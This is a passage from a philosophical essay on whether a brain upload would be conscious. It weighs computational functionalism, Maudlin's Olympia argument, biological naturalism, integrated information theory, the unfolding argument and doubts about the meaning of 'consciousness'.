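The demand for separate regions may be too strict for the computers that would run uploads. Many computers use virtual memory, in which the operating system moves data around and tracks it with pointers. The number that stands for one of Maria's neurons may change location from moment to moment, so no fixed region belongs to that neuron. But if we drop the demand altogether, an automaton with many parts becomes no harder to run than one without parts, and the trick with the list works again. Chalmers suggests that a looser rule about separateness might do, or that we could treat the computer as running a more complicated automaton with a suitable mathematical relation to the original one. A functionalist who expects uploads to be conscious has to defend some rule of this kind that admits computers that move their data but excludes the rock.

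The account includes some systems that functionalists might prefer to exclude. A clerk who simulates a brain with pen and paper seems to qualify, because if one number had been different, he would have written different numbers after it. Chalmers accepts a similar result for the Chinese room, where he expects a second mind in addition to the man's.

An object's physical behavior also doesn't always determine a single program. Consider an electronic gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If we count low and middle as 0 and high as 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If we count low as 0 and both middle and high as 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings are correct for every possible input.

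Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex automata at once, and so perhaps to have several minds. He thinks this undermines the idea that running the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers is willing to accept the extra minds. He says a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds, and we could ascribe each one to the combination of the computer and one automaton. He agrees with Searle that observers can choose among several computational descriptions of a computer. But they do not choose which descriptions are true of it, and the functionalist's claim about Maria's upload requires no more objectivity than that.

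*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) restates Chalmers's idea with newer tools for reasoning about causes, but it still leaves open which pairings to allow, even among those that get all the causes and unrealised possibilities right. It connects this question with what the states of a system represent. If the answer depended on what they represent to the people who use the system, what the system computes would again depend partly on observers.

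### A machine with idle parts

Chalmers (1996) rules out the rock by appealing to what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin (1989) had already argued in *Computation and Consciousness* that such facts cannot affect what anyone is experiencing now.

Suppose running a certain program on certain data produces a toothache. Klara is a clockwork machine that runs this program. It stores its data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0, and it checks, fills or empties one trough at a time. Since we know the data, we know which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. An engineer can therefore arrange the troughs in the order of the visits, using a pipe to join two of them wherever Klara would return to the same trough. A simple arm can then replace Klara. As the arm travels along the row, a hose and carefully placed rods fill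 and empty the troughs just as Klara would have.

The arm makes all the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it processes no information. Computational functionalists have to say that it has no toothache, since otherwise a system could be conscious without doing any real computation.

Maudlin then supplies the missing responses. At each trough he adds a float and a copy of Klara, jammed by a block of wood in the state Klara would have been in at that point. If the water is not at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block with a chain. That copy then takes over and the arm stops. He calls the whole machine Olympia. With the original data, no float moves and every copy stays still. But whatever the data had been, Olympia would have done what the program requires, so it runs the program.

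Three claims now conflict:

- Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
- A machine has the toothache only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
- Two systems in which exactly the same physical activity goes on for a period have the same experiences during it.

If computational functionalism is true, Olympia should have a toothache because it runs the program. Without the copies, the remaining arm computes nothing of interest, so it should have no toothache. Yet the arm moves and the troughs fill and empty in the same way in both cases, and the copies do nothing even when they are present.

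Smaller changes produce the same conflict. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. The metal would touch nothing, but it would jam the gears if they started to turn. Olympia would then no longer run the program and would lose its toothache. Or the chains might rust a little with every run, until they would break if anything pulled them. The toothache would end at that point, although nothing in the machine had moved differently.

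Maudlin asks how a part of Olympia could affect the rest of the machine without ever touching it. He gives no weight to intuitions about how odd it would be for clockwork to feel pain.

Putnam's and Maudlin's arguments together create a dilemma for computational functionalists. If consciousness depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances, then Olympia's toothache depends on machinery that does nothing. If it doesn't, then going through the right series of states is enough, and a rock can do that. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the second possibility against Chalmers. He argues that over a limited time every open system reproduces the trace of an automaton's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's that every open system runs every automaton. Klein (2019) also connects Maudlin's work with arguments like Putnam's, which he calls "exploding implementation"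 arguments.

### Whether idle parts can matter

One reply to Maudlin is that the idle copies do change what physically happens, because a process that would have gone differently with other inputs is a different process. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them would change the result of a different launch.

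Functionalists do better to say that a system's experiences during a period depend on what it is able to do then, as well as on what it actually does. Tononi's integrated information theory, though not a computational theory, similarly implies that silent neurons contribute to an experience if they could fire, but not if they have been disabled.

Maudlin thinks this goes against what we know about brains. If two recordings showed every neuron in a brain firing in exactly the same pattern, researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times, without asking whether someone had cut an unused connection in between. Researchers would reason this way, but that is weak evidence. A person whose neurons fire in the same pattern will also give the same reports, so no experiment of this kind could show whether the unused connection had mattered.

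Maudlin also observes that functionalists rely on similar intuitions when they ask how it could matter whether neurons or chips carry the signals. This is awkward for Chalmers, who argues in his switching argument that it would be absurd for the colours Dave experiences to change while he goes on acting as before. Sliding pieces of metal in and out of Olympia's gears would switch a toothache on and off in much the same way. But Dave's case seemed absurd because a rational person would be wrong about what he sees. If making judgements also depends on running the right program, Olympia makes none while the metal is in place, so nobody is wrong about a toothache. Maudlin finds that implausible too. He imagines a version of Olympia that solves a problem intelligently without the metal and stupidly with it, though it does exactly the same things both times.

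Another reply is that Olympia is not really performing the computation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. Chalmers's account suggests stricter conditions for performing a computation. Olympia is in a given state of the program if the arm is over a certain trough *or* if one of the copies is in that state. These are two quite different mechanisms, so his suggested condition of a uniform mechanism would exclude Olympia. If the program is that of a brain, his requirement of separate parts might also exclude it, since the position of one arm cannot serve as the separate states of billions of neurons.

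However, an engineer could apply Maudlin's trick to each neuron separately, replacing it with a chip that fires on a fixed schedule copied from an earlier run. A backup circuit would take over if the incoming signals differed from the recording. A brain made of these chips would have a part for every neuron and would respond correctly to any input. But if the inputs from the earlier run arrived again, the chips would only follow their schedules, and none would fire because another had. The condition of a uniform mechanism excludes this brain too, but it may exclude too much. Programs often store the result of a calculation to look up later. An upload that did this for a few of its neurons would also be using two mechanisms for one rule, and it is hard to believe that whether it felt pain would depend on whether it was using stored results.

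Maudlin allows that brains made of silicon or water pipes may be conscious, and that running a certain kind of program may be necessary for consciousness, but he denies that it is sufficient. He adds that if a mind does require a program, the system's actual activity must itself support the facts about what the system would have done in other circumstances. A computer running Maria's upload in the ordinary way would mostly meet this condition, because the numbers stored for some neurons cause the next numbers stored for others. The argument therefore gives Maria little reason to refuse the procedure. It does force computational functionalists either to defend the importance of idle parts or to add a condition about active causes, and if they add that condition, the right computation is no longer enough by itself for consciousness.

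### Computation and the mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner revives Searle's complaint in a stronger form. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not present his findings as the company's view. His argument is roughly this:

1. A machine performs a computation only if a mapping links its physical states, such as voltages, to abstract states.
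2. These abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in a being that has formed it from experience, as people form the concept of red from many experiences of red things.
3. The machine's physics does not supply the mapping, so a being with experiences, which Lerchner calls a mapmaker, has to supply it.
4. So computation presupposes experience and cannot be what gives rise to it.

Lerchner accepts that electronic parts settle into stable states whether or not anyone is watching, as when a transistor holds steady at 5 volts. But he thinks only a mapmaker can treat such a state as a symbol from a fixed alphabet. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the physical state changes but the computation doesn't, because the designers count both voltages as the same symbol. He adds that what a symbol means, such as pain, has no effect on the machine, because a logic gate switches when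 a voltage crosses a threshold.

Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* similarly treats computation as part of how we describe a system, not as part of the system itself.

Functionalists will reject the claim that a computer's abstract states are concepts. The drinks machine can be in state B even if nobody has a concept of that state, because only the state's place in the machine's table matters. The point about the logic gate is not decisive either, because someone could make the same point about a neuron, which fires because charged particles cross its membrane and not because anything hurts. Lerchner answers that in a living organism the experience is made of the physical process and so shares its causal powers. But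 a functionalist can say the same about pain and organised activity in a computer, so Lerchner needs a reason why only his version could be true.

### Labels and physical organisation

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai replied to Lerchner by distinguishing how a system is interpreted from how it works. They agree with him that interpretation depends on us. In one of his examples, the same series of voltages could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the music backwards and upside down, or share prices. An engineer can likewise call a certain voltage "1" or "0", but her choice doesn't affect whether that voltage opens the next gate in the circuit.

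On their view, a computational property can matter to consciousness only if it stays the same however we rename the system's states, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone rotates the axes of the graph. A coin's being "heads" does not qualify, because it depends on a convention. The property must also belong to an organisation of parts that constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in how the system responds to interference. A recording of a brain's activity fails this test because altering one moment of it leaves the rest unchanged, whereas altering a brain's activity would affect what the brain did next. A metal strip that bends when it warms up also fails because, although it does respond to heat, it has no set of parts that affect one another in the required way.

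According to Ma and Kanai, Lerchner's paper answers this kind of reply by arguing that a scientist who identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already labelled it. A defender of his view could add that choosing which kinds of interference to test is another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that a label cannot be wrong about a system in the way a scientific description can. Writing "0" where others write "1" won't change the result of any experiment, but if a scientist divides a circuit into parts and predicts that disturbing one will affect another, an experiment may prove her wrong.

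This reply succeeds against the argument from labels. Lerchner may be right that nothing is a symbol unless it is a symbol for somebody. But to reach his conclusion about machines, he must also show that the physical organisation that remains when we ignore the labels cannot amount to experience, and the arbitrariness of labels does not show this. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their view may not count as computational functionalism for readers who reserve the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets, but the name does not affect Maria's decision.

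Ma and Kanai's view is more vulnerable on grain, the level of detail at which a system is described. They concede that scientists must first choose the system's boundary, its variables and the kinds of interference to consider. After that, they say, the system's own behaviour can determine the right grain. But researchers have proposed several measures for finding it, and Ma and Kanai admit that different measures can select different grains in the same system. The gate with three voltage levels illustrates a related difficulty. If it feeds a device that reacts only to high voltages, we have a reason in the circuit itself to call it an AND gate. If every device in the circuit has the same three levels, we have no reason to prefer AND to OR. Perhaps the circuit's real organisation is the three-level one behind both readings, in which case neither reading describes the organisation that matters.

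In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) apply their theory to uploads and similar systems. They first define when two states of a system are the same functional state. States *x* and *y* are the same if, for every possible series of future inputs, the system would give the same output starting from either one. By this standard the drinks machine has two states whatever anyone calls them, because a nickel gets the customer a drink in one but not in the other. The definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so it treats a brain and a lookup table with the same behaviour as equivalent. The paper therefore extends it to cover the results of intervening on the system's internal parts and measuring them.

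Kanai and Ma also require that any grouping of physical states into one computational state reflect a difference that affects how the system itself behaves. This provides a test for arbitrary groupings, a complaint that Chalmers set aside. The rock fails the test because nothing it does depends on whether it is in "either *s*₁ or *s*₃" as opposed to "either *s*₂ or *s*₄". Olympia is harder to exclude. Kanai and Ma accept Maudlin's argument as an objection to cruder forms of computational functionalism. But if the test is how a system would respond to interference, the jammed copies of Klara seem to matter too, since their purpose is to respond to changes in the data.

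Their main result is that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, then a simulation with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, and calling it a simulation is no objection. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness does depend on causal organisation, or that any present computer has the right organisation. Anyone who denies that Maria's upload feels pain must therefore either identify some relevant organisation that the computer lacks or argue that organisation is not enough for consciousness.

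A computer simulating a brain arguably has the brain's organisation. If a technician changed the number stored for one neuron, the numbers for the neurons connected to it would change as the neurons themselves would have, so the organisation is in the machine and not just in our description of it. A critic can reply that the relevant parts are the transistors, whose connections look nothing like a brain's. The functionalist then has to explain why the brain should be compared with the stored numbers rather than the transistors.

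## The view that the physical make-up of a brain matters

Biological naturalists think Maria's upload feels nothing because the computer is not alive. Supporters of integrated information theory also think it feels nothing, but because the computer's circuits do not affect one another the way neurons do.

### Consciousness as a biological process

Although Searle proposed the Chinese room argument, he thought that some machines can have minds, since he considered the brain a machine. In his view, the brain causes consciousness through its biochemistry, much as a stomach digests food, and simulating either process would not reproduce its effects. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and that people might one day build a conscious machine if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered it an empirical question which materials have these powers, and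 he did not say which of the brain's properties provide them.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, proposes an answer. He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he does not insist that living things must contain carbon. His argument runs roughly like this:

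1. What a person perceives is her brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from her senses.
2. The brain makes similar guesses about the body, and their main purpose is to keep the body alive.
3. The work of staying alive also goes on inside each neuron, which has to keep itself going.
4. A living cell continually produces the parts it consists of, so nobody can separate what it does from what it is.
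5. So conscious experience probably depends on living material.

The first two steps come from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain predicts its own inputs and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The brain can also act to make a prediction come true. When someone stands up, for example, her blood pressure has to rise briefly or she will faint, and a prediction of higher pressure can serve as the target. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad while visual experiences present objects in space, because the brain uses the predictions behind vision to find out what is there and those behind emotion to control the body.

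For the fourth step, Seth contrasts a cell with a factory. A car factory turns raw materials into cars but does not build itself, whereas a cell uses what it takes in to rebuild its own parts and the boundary around them. Biologists call this process autopoiesis, or self-production.

He connects perception with the life of the cell through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist. An organism survives only if it stays within a small range of states, so over time it has to avoid sensory signals that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. It cannot measure the improbability of a signal *s*, which is −log *p*(*s*), but it can reduce a quantity *F*, the variational free energy, that is never smaller:

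*F* ≥ −log *p*(*s*)

Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing *F* amounts to reducing prediction errors. Metabolism also reduces free energy, in the chemical sense. Seth suggests that the two reductions are in some physical sense the same, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means.

A functionalist can accept the first two steps. Programs can make predictions and correct them, and an artificial body with a battery to charge and joints to protect would give Maria's upload something to regulate. Seth agrees that a robot might regulate itself, though it would not produce its own parts. The argument therefore depends on why producing one's own parts should matter to experience, and it gives little support for this. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. According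 to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, Seth shows that the brain has non-computational features that could be essential to consciousness, but gives no strong evidence that they are. A patient's neurons also keep maintaining themselves under general anaesthesia, when she apparently experiences nothing. Seth can accept this, since he claims only that life is necessary for experience, but self-production then does not explain the difference between a waking patient and an anaesthetised one.

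Seth says his case may be wrong. He adds that every conscious being we know of is alive, and he thinks this makes biological naturalism no more speculative than computational functionalism. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that every conscious being we know of also lives on Earth, and that this is no reason to think only Earth can support consciousness.

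### Whether living material matters only for what it does

Functionalists have a general reply to any list of biological properties. Metabolism, for example, affects a mind by powering neurons and changing when they fire. If that is why it matters, anything else with the same effects could take its place. If nothing else can have the same effects, silicon minds are impossible, but functionalism is still true.

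Rosa Cao's argument about neurons is compatible with functionalism, but Block's view is not. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, explains that Cao thinks biology is necessary because only biology can perform a certain function, while Block thinks it contributes something beyond that function. In 2022 Block remarked that the only systems we are sure are sentient turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and that we would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter.

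Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could ever support a view like Block's. A circuit and a set of water pipes can both work as an AND gate, processing information in the same way and differing only in their physical make-up. Suppose such differences decide whether a system is conscious, and surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip, as in Dave's case. The patient could lose some experience, but researchers could never detect the loss, because they learn what people experience from their reports and other behaviour, which would stay the same. Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are getting closer. Researchers have implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes of light. A biological naturalist of this kind would have to wonder whether the patient really saw them.

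The example is weaker than it seems because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, and a biological naturalist can say that those neurons produced the experience. The chip argument is better, but it applies to both sides, because the patient's reports, like Dave's, cannot show that her experience has survived either. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a view like Block's could be true, but object that scientists could not use it.

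Seth is willing to grant the functionalist that whatever looks like an intrinsic property of living matter may turn out, at a finer level, to be a pattern of causes and effects. But he argues that some functions, such as digestion, involve particular materials by definition. If feeling pain is such a function, pain matters for what it does and Maria's upload still lacks it. The functionalist's general reply therefore supports functionalism but not computational functionalism, which also requires that the relevant causes and effects can all take place among symbols.

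### Integrated information

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that experience depends on physical organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes it as the claim that consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they take every experience to have and derive what a physical system must be like to have experiences. One of these features is integration. Someone who sees a red book has one experience of it, not separate experiences of its colour and shape. On this theory, the physical basis of the experience must therefore also be a single whole, whose parts affect one another in ways they could not if separate.

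The theory's measure of this is Φ (phi), which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains as the extent to which the whole influences the parts of a system while the parts keep their distinct functions. To test whether a system is a whole, a theorist imagines cutting the connections between its parts and calculates how much this would change what the system's present state determines about its past and future states. The result depends on the cut that causes the least change.

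For example, if two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position, the pair is integrated. Every cut makes a difference, because a switch that has lost its signal could end up in either position. If B copies A but A ignores B, blocking signals from B to A changes nothing, so the pair fails the test. Any network in which signals only move forwards also fails, however large it is. Recent versions of the theory use a small φ for the result of this test, and Φ for the amount of causal structure in a system that passes it.

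Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to computers. One of their examples, which *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises, starts with four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. Each gate is on or off, so together they have sixteen possible states, and the gates' rules fix what follows each one. The simulator is a simple general-purpose computer with 117 gates. The comparison has four steps:

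1. A programmer gives the computer the rules of PQRS. It then does everything that PQRS does.
2. The theorists analyse the four original gates and find that they form a single integrated whole.
3. They analyse the 117 gates of the computer in the same way. For the computer as a whole, φ is 0, and only small groups of its gates are integrated, each with a trivial causal structure.
4. They consider what would change if the computer simulated some other system. The small groups and their structures would stay the same.

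On this theory, the program does not affect what the computer experiences, if it experiences anything. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

A computer could match a brain's internal steps as well as its outputs and still differ from it in causal structure. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that give the same outputs and move through equivalent sequences of internal states. They differ in which parts affect which, so the theory assigns them different causal structures, and one of them splits in two instead of forming a single whole.

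The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense that we are. A version of Chalmers's Robot with a chip for each neuron might therefore be conscious. But if surgeons moved the chips' work to an ordinary computer outside the skull, Robot would stop having experiences, even though it would keep talking about the basketball game.

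The four-gate example shows what the theory implies, but not that it is true. It also depends on treating the computer's hardware gates as the parts to analyse. Kanai and Ma call this an external choice, since the units that matter to the computer's own organisation might be combinations of hardware elements. They also question the rule that only the most integrated level of a system can be conscious. Without that rule, a simulation might have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of its transistors. Supporters of the theory can answer that a gate is a physical thing with its own effects, whereas a simulated neuron has effects only because the gates do. Functionalists will reply that a real neuron, too, has effects only because its molecules do.

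### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues published an objection to any theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, which they called the unfolding argument:

1. For any network with feedback loops, there is another network that has no loops and gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. Experiments on consciousness rely on reports and other behaviour, which are outputs.
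3. So the two networks would give the same results in every experiment.
4. According to integrated information theory, the first may be conscious but the second cannot be.
5. So no experiment could support what the theory says about the difference between them.

Kanai and Ma give an example small enough to follow by hand. A device has two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*. Meanwhile *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. Suppose that both registers start at 0 and the device receives a single 1:

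| Step | Input | *x* (output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two registers pass the 1 back and forth, so the output keeps alternating. To unfold the device, an engineer builds a separate pair of registers for each row of the table and connects each pair only to the next. The new device gives the same outputs for as many steps as it has pairs, but nothing in it affects anything earlier in the chain, so its φ is 0. Unfolding a brain would require a gigantic network to cover even a short period, but the network would give the same reports as the brain.

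*IIT 4.0* accepts the first premise and says that a system without feedback cannot be conscious. It answers that "being is not doing", so two systems can do the same things and differ in what they are. Supporters of the theory start from experience itself, which each of us knows in our own case without consulting a report. Tononi and Koch want the theory to explain facts about human brains, such as why the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness and the cerebellum does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons. If the theory did this well, it might deserve some trust about systems whose reports don't prove whether they are conscious.

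Doerig and two colleagues replied in 2022 that first-person experience cannot support such theories. An unfolded copy of Tononi would appeal to its own experience in the same words. This is a real difficulty, but it does not show that the theory is false, and it also applies to views that its inventors may not want to challenge. Block's machine with a stored reply for every remark would also pass every test of behaviour, so functionalists who think it lacks a mind because of how it works inside cannot support this with reports either. Pelczar avoids the problem by accepting that anything with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has a mind like yours, even if a gigantic set of spreadsheets produces the outputs.

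Kanai and Ma take the other option and require the internal mechanisms to match. Holding *y* at 0 in the original device changes every later step. Producing the same effect in the unfolded device requires holding a series of registers at 0. An engineer can observe this difference, so the two devices are distinguishable. But she cannot observe whether the difference matters to experience, which is what the unfolding argument was about.

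### How much of a brain a program has to include

The most pressing question for Maria is whether a record of how her neurons connect, with rules for when they fire, leaves out anything that matters. McLean's practical version of computational functionalism requires that it does not. Someone can doubt this without believing that life or Φ is especially important.

Seth describes what would have to be true for the firing of neurons to be the right level. A level of description is causally closed if knowing about, or interfering with, the finer details adds nothing to what we can predict or control at that level. Engineers design computers to be like this. A programmer can ignore the voltages in a chip because the chip corrects small variations before they affect the program. Evolution had no reason to keep the levels apart, and there is evidence that it did not:

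- Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes and does not follow the connections between neurons.
- Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain.
- Some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their firing depends on their metabolism.
- Electric fields may influence when neurons fire. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that the fields of mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, play a role in consciousness, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting them.
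- Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may be necessary for conscious processing in humans, according to one proposal that Klatzmann and Doerig cite.

An experiment by the computer scientist Adrian Thompson shows that selection can produce such entanglement even in silicon. He configured chips for various tasks using a program that imitates evolution. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their parts lay relative to the power supply, and others only at a certain room temperature. Such a circuit might no longer work if someone copied its wiring diagram onto another chip.

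The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for computation that cannot be separated from the hardware it runs on. Seth uses the idea to argue from energy use. Keeping software independent of hardware requires constantly correcting errors, which takes a great deal of energy as systems grow. Brains use very little energy, so they probably do not keep the two separate. This is a good reason to doubt that a brain contains a separate program that could be copied, but a weaker reason to doubt that a detailed enough simulation could reproduce what the brain does, because the simulation can include the brain's hardware.

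The same applies to most of the evidence above. A replacement chip would have to detect real nitric oxide at an enormous number of points, but a simulation can represent it with numbers. Tracking it would take much more computation and require measurements that Maria's technicians never took. The evidence is therefore strong against a program that includes only neurons and connections, but much weaker against uploading in general.

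Some of what happens in a brain is random, and a program can reproduce the statistics of random events but not the particular events. Brain activity also changes continuously, while a digital computer rounds its numbers. Brains may be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow quickly, and in that case rounding would soon make a simulation diverge from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this with the weather. Rounding errors ruin a forecast for a particular day several weeks ahead, but climate models still capture how storms form, how big they get and how fast they move. Maria's upload would not have exactly the thoughts that Maria would have had, but her own thoughts would also have been different if a few molecules had moved differently. It is hard to see why consciousness should require one exact course of events when many others were possible in the living brain.

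Klatzmann and Doerig ask biological naturalists to identify a feature that only living systems can have and to show that it matters to consciousness. They do not conclude that biology is irrelevant. So far, the evidence for any given feature tends to support only one of these two claims. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way some neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same. Nor has anyone shown that consciousness depends on other features that may be extremely hard to build into a machine. A proper test would check a prediction that experience disappears when a certain feature does. Lane's proposal about anaesthetics offers such a prediction, but anaesthetics also change how neurons fire, so the fields might not be responsible.

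They hold that studying biology can guide researchers towards the kinds of processing that matter, but that finding that a system is biological does not settle whether it is conscious. They add that biological naturalism and computational functionalism could both be true, if only living things can perform the right computations, or both false, if consciousness depends on something that is neither computational nor unique to living things. Tests of this sort can show which processes accompany reports of experience in humans, but not whether a simulation of those processes would be enough for experience, because Block and Tononi expect a good simulation to give the same reports.

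### Ordinary chips and brain-like hardware

Engineers have also built neuromorphic hardware, which resembles a nervous system more closely than ordinary chips do. Some of these devices communicate in brief pulses like those of neurons, and some use continuously varying quantities instead of digits. If Maria could choose between an ordinary computer and a much more advanced device of this kind, the views would give her different advice:

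| View | Upload on ordinary digital chips | Brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness requires computations tied to particular materials | Doubtful, because a digital version may only approximate them | Conscious if the hardware can perform them |
| Consciousness requires non-computational processes, such as fields or exact timing | Probably not conscious, because the program only represents them | Conscious if the hardware really has these processes |
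| Consciousness requires living material, as Seth is inclined to think | Not conscious | Not conscious unless the hardware is in some sense alive |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole, whatever program it runs | Conscious if its physical connections give it a causal structure like a brain's |

Calling a device "neuromorphic" would not be enough for Tononi, because it might still fall into fragments, as the 117-gate computer does, if it sent its pulses through a few shared digital circuits. It would not be enough for Seth either, because a chip that fires like a neuron does not rebuild itself. Seth's view is more favourable to a device that contains living neurons, which researchers have already connected to electronics. But if Maria wanted a body that would not age or die, a brain that has to keep itself alive would give her much less of what she wanted.

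## The argument that "consciousness" means too many things

So far, Maria's advisers have disagreed about what consciousness depends on while assuming that they all mean the same thing by the word. Alan Turing refused to assume this about the word "think". His 1950 paper introducing the Turing test began with the question "Can machines think?" and noted that answering it required defining "machine" and "think". Taking those definitions from ordinary usage, he wrote, would mean answering the question with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced it with a clearer question, whether a machine could do well in the test, which he called the imitation game. He considered the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

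A replacement like this would not help Maria, because her upload could do well in the game whether or not it felt anything. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but thought nobody had to solve it before answering his new question.

### Several senses of one word

Other writers kept the word "consciousness" and tried to separate its meanings. In his 1995 paper, Block distinguished access from phenomenal consciousness and called consciousness a mongrel concept, because people use one word for several concepts and phenomena. He also listed self-consciousness, which requires a concept of oneself, and monitoring consciousness, which is keeping track of one's own mental states. He thought that mixing these meanings led to bad arguments. For example, a thirsty patient with blindsight does not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field, and some researchers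 concluded that the function of experience is to let information guide action. But the patient lacks both experience of the glass and access to the information, and the lack of access may be enough to explain why he doesn't reach.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called "consciousness" a suitcase word. He thought people use the word for many different mental activities, such as remembering, planning and noticing what one is doing, and that these need separate explanations.

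*Concepts and definitions of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2025) distinguishes three uses of "conscious". A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive. It is conscious *of* something when it perceives that thing or thinks of it as present. A mental state can itself be conscious, but not all are, since some perception is subliminal. Confusing these uses causes mistakes. For example, a frog may be awake and conscious of a fly although none of its mental states is conscious.

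Maria's upload is arguably conscious in the first two senses, because it responds to its surroundings and detects the stove. It remains open whether its pain is a conscious state. This ambiguity is a reason to say which sense we mean, as Block does. The ambiguity would be a more serious problem if people still meant different things when they looked inward and reported that they were conscious.

### Thirty conversations about consciousness

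The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that they do. Between 2008 and 2018 he had long, informal conversations about consciousness, mostly with academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics, and he remembers about thirty of them. He began by asking people whether they were conscious, and left out the three or so who said no or that they didn't know. The others told him that they could just sense it. Critch then asked them to attend to whatever they were sensing and describe its structure, in enough detail that someone could in principle write a program to check for the same process in another mind. If they answered "awareness" or "experience", he pushed them to describe parts and processes instead, often several times. Most conversations lasted between one and three hours. These are the answers he remembers:

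| What people took consciousness to be | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Introspection, in which parts of the mind examine other parts | 3 |
| A sense that one's life has a purpose | 3 |
| A sense that one's experience forms a coherent whole | 2 |
| Feeling the bodily and mental sides of an emotion at once | 2 |
| Feeling distinct bodily states, such as hunger or fatigue | 2 |
| Pleasure and pain | 2 |
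| Perceiving one's own perception | 2 |
| Awareness of awareness | 2 |
| Sensing that words and images refer to real things | 2 |
| A sense of where one's body and limbs are | 2 |
| The feeling of being awake | 2 |
| Alertness to one's surroundings | 2 |
| A sense of being unique and separate from other minds | 2 |
| A sense that one's mind is located behind one's eyes | 1 or 2 |
| A sense of which mental processes are one's own | 1 |
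| Remembering the storing of one's memories, as part of a life story | 1 |
| The sense of balance | 1 |

After most of the conversations, Critch told people what others had said, and he recalls that more than 80 per cent of them seemed surprised.

Critch thinks this happens because people learn to use "consciousness" for whatever they find in themselves and value for its own sake. He remembers everyone he asked calling consciousness valuable, except the person who described the sense of balance. Someone who prizes introspection and someone who prizes the capacity for pleasure can agree that conscious beings deserve protection without noticing that they have different beings in mind. Critch calls such a group a conflationary alliance. It is large because its central word is confused, and it would split if its members said exactly what they meant, so they tend to resist clarification. In one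 of his invented examples, a woman who hears that pigs are conscious replies that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is, and keeps eating her pork chop. Critch now usually suggests that people drop the word and discuss a more specific question.

The evidence for this is thin, as Critch partly admits. He took few notes, had no second observer, and wrote the answers down from memory. He suspects he remembers answers better if more than one person gave them. When someone had several views, he kept talking with them until they settled on one main idea, which may have made people's views look more different from one another than they were. His account of alliances goes further than his interviews, in which he did not examine how groups form or whether they resist clarification.

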